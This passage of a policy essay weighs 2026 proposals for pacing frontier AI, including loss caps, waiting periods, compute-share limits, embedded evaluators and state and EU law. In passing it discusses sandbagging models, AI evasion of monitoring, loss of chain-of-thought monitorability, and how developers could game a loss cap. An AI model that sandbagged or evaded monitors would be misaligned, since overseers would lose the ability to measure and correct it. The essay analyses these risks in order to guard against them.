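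On November 30, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability to loss but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan replied four days later that the aim should be to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, meaning AI systems that build their own successors with nobody in control. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The last two measures capture the danger much more directly than loss does, but they are harder to agree on, as the dispute over Anthropic's own acceleration showed.

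In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit as one of five principles for American law. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit would end when the period did, whether or not the model had improved, though the government could separately block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as a trial of this rule.

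Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect of such a wait with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because each generation of models adds to it. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would add 30 days of delay per generation, because the older model would keep working at half the speed. Over about four generations, that would add up to 120 days.

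In the September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. If the 60-day result scales proportionally, gaining one year would require waiting about six months.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar results, but they come from the same group's modelling, so the two calculations are not independent. In the modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run gained only an estimated two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

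The AI Futures Project had published its own ideas in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options, starting with the easiest to carry out:

| Option | What auditors would check | Limit | What changes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether companies use all their computing to serve customers, for example | No improvement in frontier models, including internal ones | A rule that allows training again is ready |
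| Shares of computing | How companies use their computing | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety work, with its code and outputs published | The government adjusts the shares as it measures capability, for instance with ECI and some private benchmarks |
| Older models for research | When each model finished training | AI research may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier | Newer models qualify as they age |
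| Maximum risk | Estimates by several outside risk assessors | For example, less than 1% existential risk a month | A company with a stronger safety case can go further |

They recommend choosing only one of the two middle options. The shares of computing in the table would leave 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. A company that now uses half its computing for that work would have to cut it tenfold, and by Cotra's square-root formula its researchers would find better methods about a third as fast. Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to judge what counts as safety research, because a company is unlikely to use this computing to develop valuable new training methods if its rivals can read the results.

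If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, the newest model's time horizon is 1.1 times that of a model that is 14 days old, 1.5 times that of one that is 60 days old, and 5.7 times that of one that is nine months old.

The risk limit comes closest to what people care about, and Lifland and colleagues consider it the best option if assessors can make it work. But a 1% risk each month compounds to about 11% over a year, which few people would knowingly accept, and the estimates would be subjective. Lifland and colleagues warn that this option is the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

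### Objections to a cap on loss

A single limit on loss per token would treat companies differently, because their tokens differ in length. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, at 0.2 nats per byte, but one uses four-byte tokens and the other three-byte tokens. Their losses per token are then 0.8 and 0.6, so a limit of 0.7 would stop the second company but not the first. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test text, and the limit could then be set in nats per byte.

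Gaming is more serious because companies normally want a good benchmark score, but under a cap they want a bad one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens.

The trick also works with a less extreme model. A developer could train a model with a loss of 0.68 to give the right token a probability of one in a billion in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens would add 20.7 nats instead of the usual 0.68, raising the average loss to about 0.88. On OpenAI's scale, the model would then appear to predict no better than GPT-4.5.

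An auditor would catch this quickly by looking at the loss on each token. Unusual training data, a changed tokenizer or an objective other than next-token prediction would be harder to judge, because any of these might have a legitimate purpose. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out hidden ability. Similar training restored the performance of the sandbagging models described earlier. Larsen and colleagues also point out that a loss limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

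Companies could also comply with the cap and focus on reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates from open models that capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval of 35% to 75% of the current pace. A safety buffer that now lasts ten months would then last about 19 months, with a range of 13 to 29. The real gain could be smaller, because the estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve both stages of training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build something smarter despite the cap.

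They reply that this makes the cap incomplete but not harmful, and that developers could add other limits once they had agreed on one. Kaplan disagrees that the cap is harmless and, according to oaoage, fears that it would push development towards reinforcement learning and that this could be more dangerous.

However, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results showing that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. A cap on loss would therefore help preserve the monitoring that Pachocki wants to replace before anyone goes further, but only partly, since changes to a model's architecture can also increase unwritten reasoning. Nobody has compared this benefit with the danger Kaplan describes. Directly measuring how well models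 evade monitoring, as Anthropic proposes, would do more to settle the matter than further argument about loss.

Judging by the changes they ask for, the objection that worries Larsen and colleagues most is that companies would keep finding better methods that the cap stopped them from using. If methods improve threefold a year and the cap holds for two years, the first run after it lifts could have nine times the effective compute with no more chips, which would exceed a sixfold safety buffer. If gw is right that OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026 because two years of improvements arrived together, a smaller jump of this kind has already happened. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods while the cap is in place.

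Almost every way of slowing down can be quickly reversed. A company that moves its computing from research to customers can move it back, and a model held for 60 days is ready on the 61st. Larsen and colleagues argue that the progress stored up under a cap makes the cap harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the earlier delay prevented. Developers could also raise the cap in small steps and run tests after each one. Larsen and colleagues would favour the cap much more if it came with a limit on new pretraining methods, but that would require auditors to police what researchers discover as well as what they train.

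Finally, nobody knows which loss is dangerous, including Pachocki, who expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned, because they think AI progress should already slow down for several reasons, including poor security. This reply will not persuade a company that thinks its present models are safe. A better argument for such a company is that the limit is a point at which to pause and examine its models, so it only has to come before the danger, not mark exactly where it begins. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI could reach the range Pachocki gives within months.

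A cap on loss is therefore worth having as one of several limits, and a poor choice as the only one.

### The case against slowing down

Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued against mandatory government testing of models before release. He wrote that testing would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". He also considers AI "too powerful to centralize", worrying that a government able to hold back models could favour some companies or keep the technology for itself.

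Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. That answers the fear that rules would leave no competition, but restaurants, unlike AI developers, don't compete with rivals in Beijing, and a delay of a few months matters less to them.

Lifland and colleagues have a better reply about China, where developers learn partly from American models by training on their outputs or possibly by stealing weights and methods. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down, though it would still lose some because Chinese companies also do their own research.

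The rivalry matters more the longer the delay. Amodei's wait would cause a modelled delay of two to five months, which would use up only part of a one-year lead. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume research as slowly as it can if China is determined to race.

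Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. It could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and it would delay benefits such as new medical treatments. Amodei mentions in the September essay that one of Amodei's parents died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Anyone proposing a delay has to count such losses, which the models of takeoff dates don't include.

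Amodei and Lifland nevertheless agree that progress should be slower than it would be without limits. They disagree about whether a few months of extra safety work can be enough. A waiting period in the United States may suffice if so, but no limit that covers only American companies will provide ten years if the work takes that long.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors need different access to check different shared limits. To check a loss cap, an auditor has to run the pretrained model on a secret text and inspect how the company trained the model. To check a waiting period, the auditor needs logs of which models did research and when, including work that one AI agent handed to another. To check limits on shares of computing, the auditor needs records from every cluster the company uses. An auditor who visited only before each release would miss most of this, since research happens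 all year.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described. Anthropic committed to this on its own in September and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the government and AI companies, recommends similar steps across the industry.

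Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the plan in more detail. Evaluators from several organisations would see internal processes, systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams see. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor three things:

- how much AI research AI systems do themselves
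- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents
- how the company divides its computing between different kinds of work

These measures are useful for a speed limit because they show what is driving progress before that progress appears in a finished model. They also suit the proposal to divide up computing, since Anthropic would already be collecting most of the figures an auditor needs.

Access doesn't help the public much if the evaluator can't publish what it finds. For its autumn assessment, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This arrangement prevents a company from quietly removing bad news. But most of the best evidence was missing, so readers had to trust METR's judgment instead of checking its reasoning. METR couldn't describe some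 of the redactions without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

If a second evaluator with the same access independently reached the same verdict, and the company had chosen neither evaluator, the public would have better grounds for believing it, even if both reports were heavily redacted. A shared limit could also reduce the need for redaction. An auditor can announce that a model is below the limit without revealing how the company trained it, whereas an explanation of why progress doubled is bound to contain secrets.

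Plans for outside evaluation also differ in what an evaluator can do about a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compared federal plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan, which resembles how the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. An evaluator without that power can still embarrass a company publicly, but this works poorly when the important evidence is secret.

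### What the law already requires

The laws in force mostly require companies to set their own thresholds and report on them. Neither California's SB 53 nor the European Union's Code of Practice limits how fast capabilities may grow.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess them. The state doesn't set the thresholds or a fixed test interval. Developers must follow their own frameworks, review them at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold just before a model reached it, as long as it gave its reasons.

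Besides the regular summaries of risk from internal use, the law requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

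In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign it has to satisfy the Act by other means.

The Code covers more of the alarm calculation than SB 53 does. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for tests that failed to show all a model can do. The estimate and the margin correspond to the growth, elicitation and error terms in the formula for the alarm level, though the Code gives no figures for them. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points before a model's release, then complete a full assessment and send a report to the EU's AI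 Office when they put the model on the market. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A company could comply with all this while its pace of progress doubled. It would have to revise its estimate of when it would reach the next tier, but neither set of rules specifies a rate of progress that would require any other action. The public learned of Anthropic's November determination from a securities filing.

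### Bills that would go further

Amodei says Anthropic supported several state transparency laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but he now thinks transparency is not enough. Some members of Congress have proposed going further. On November 19, 2026, three representatives from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would also let states pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies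 to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't say whether the bill would limit how fast capabilities may grow. The emergency authority it describes depends on the danger a model poses, so fast growth alone might not trigger it.

A California bill would slow research directly. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that from April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing that very large developers may spend on frontier AI research. It would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

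SB 27 also includes a waiting period like Amodei's, counted from the last change to a model's weights. During that period the developer could train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but not for automating frontier research. Counting from the last change prevents a company from beginning the waiting period with a weak early version and then continuing to train it. However, better tools don't change the weights, so they could make a model much more useful for research after its waiting period without triggering a new one.

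Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill could lead to direct limits on how capable AI systems become and how quickly, which the government would adjust over time. Mowshowitz now endorses the bill because self-improving AI could be less than a year away, but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively.
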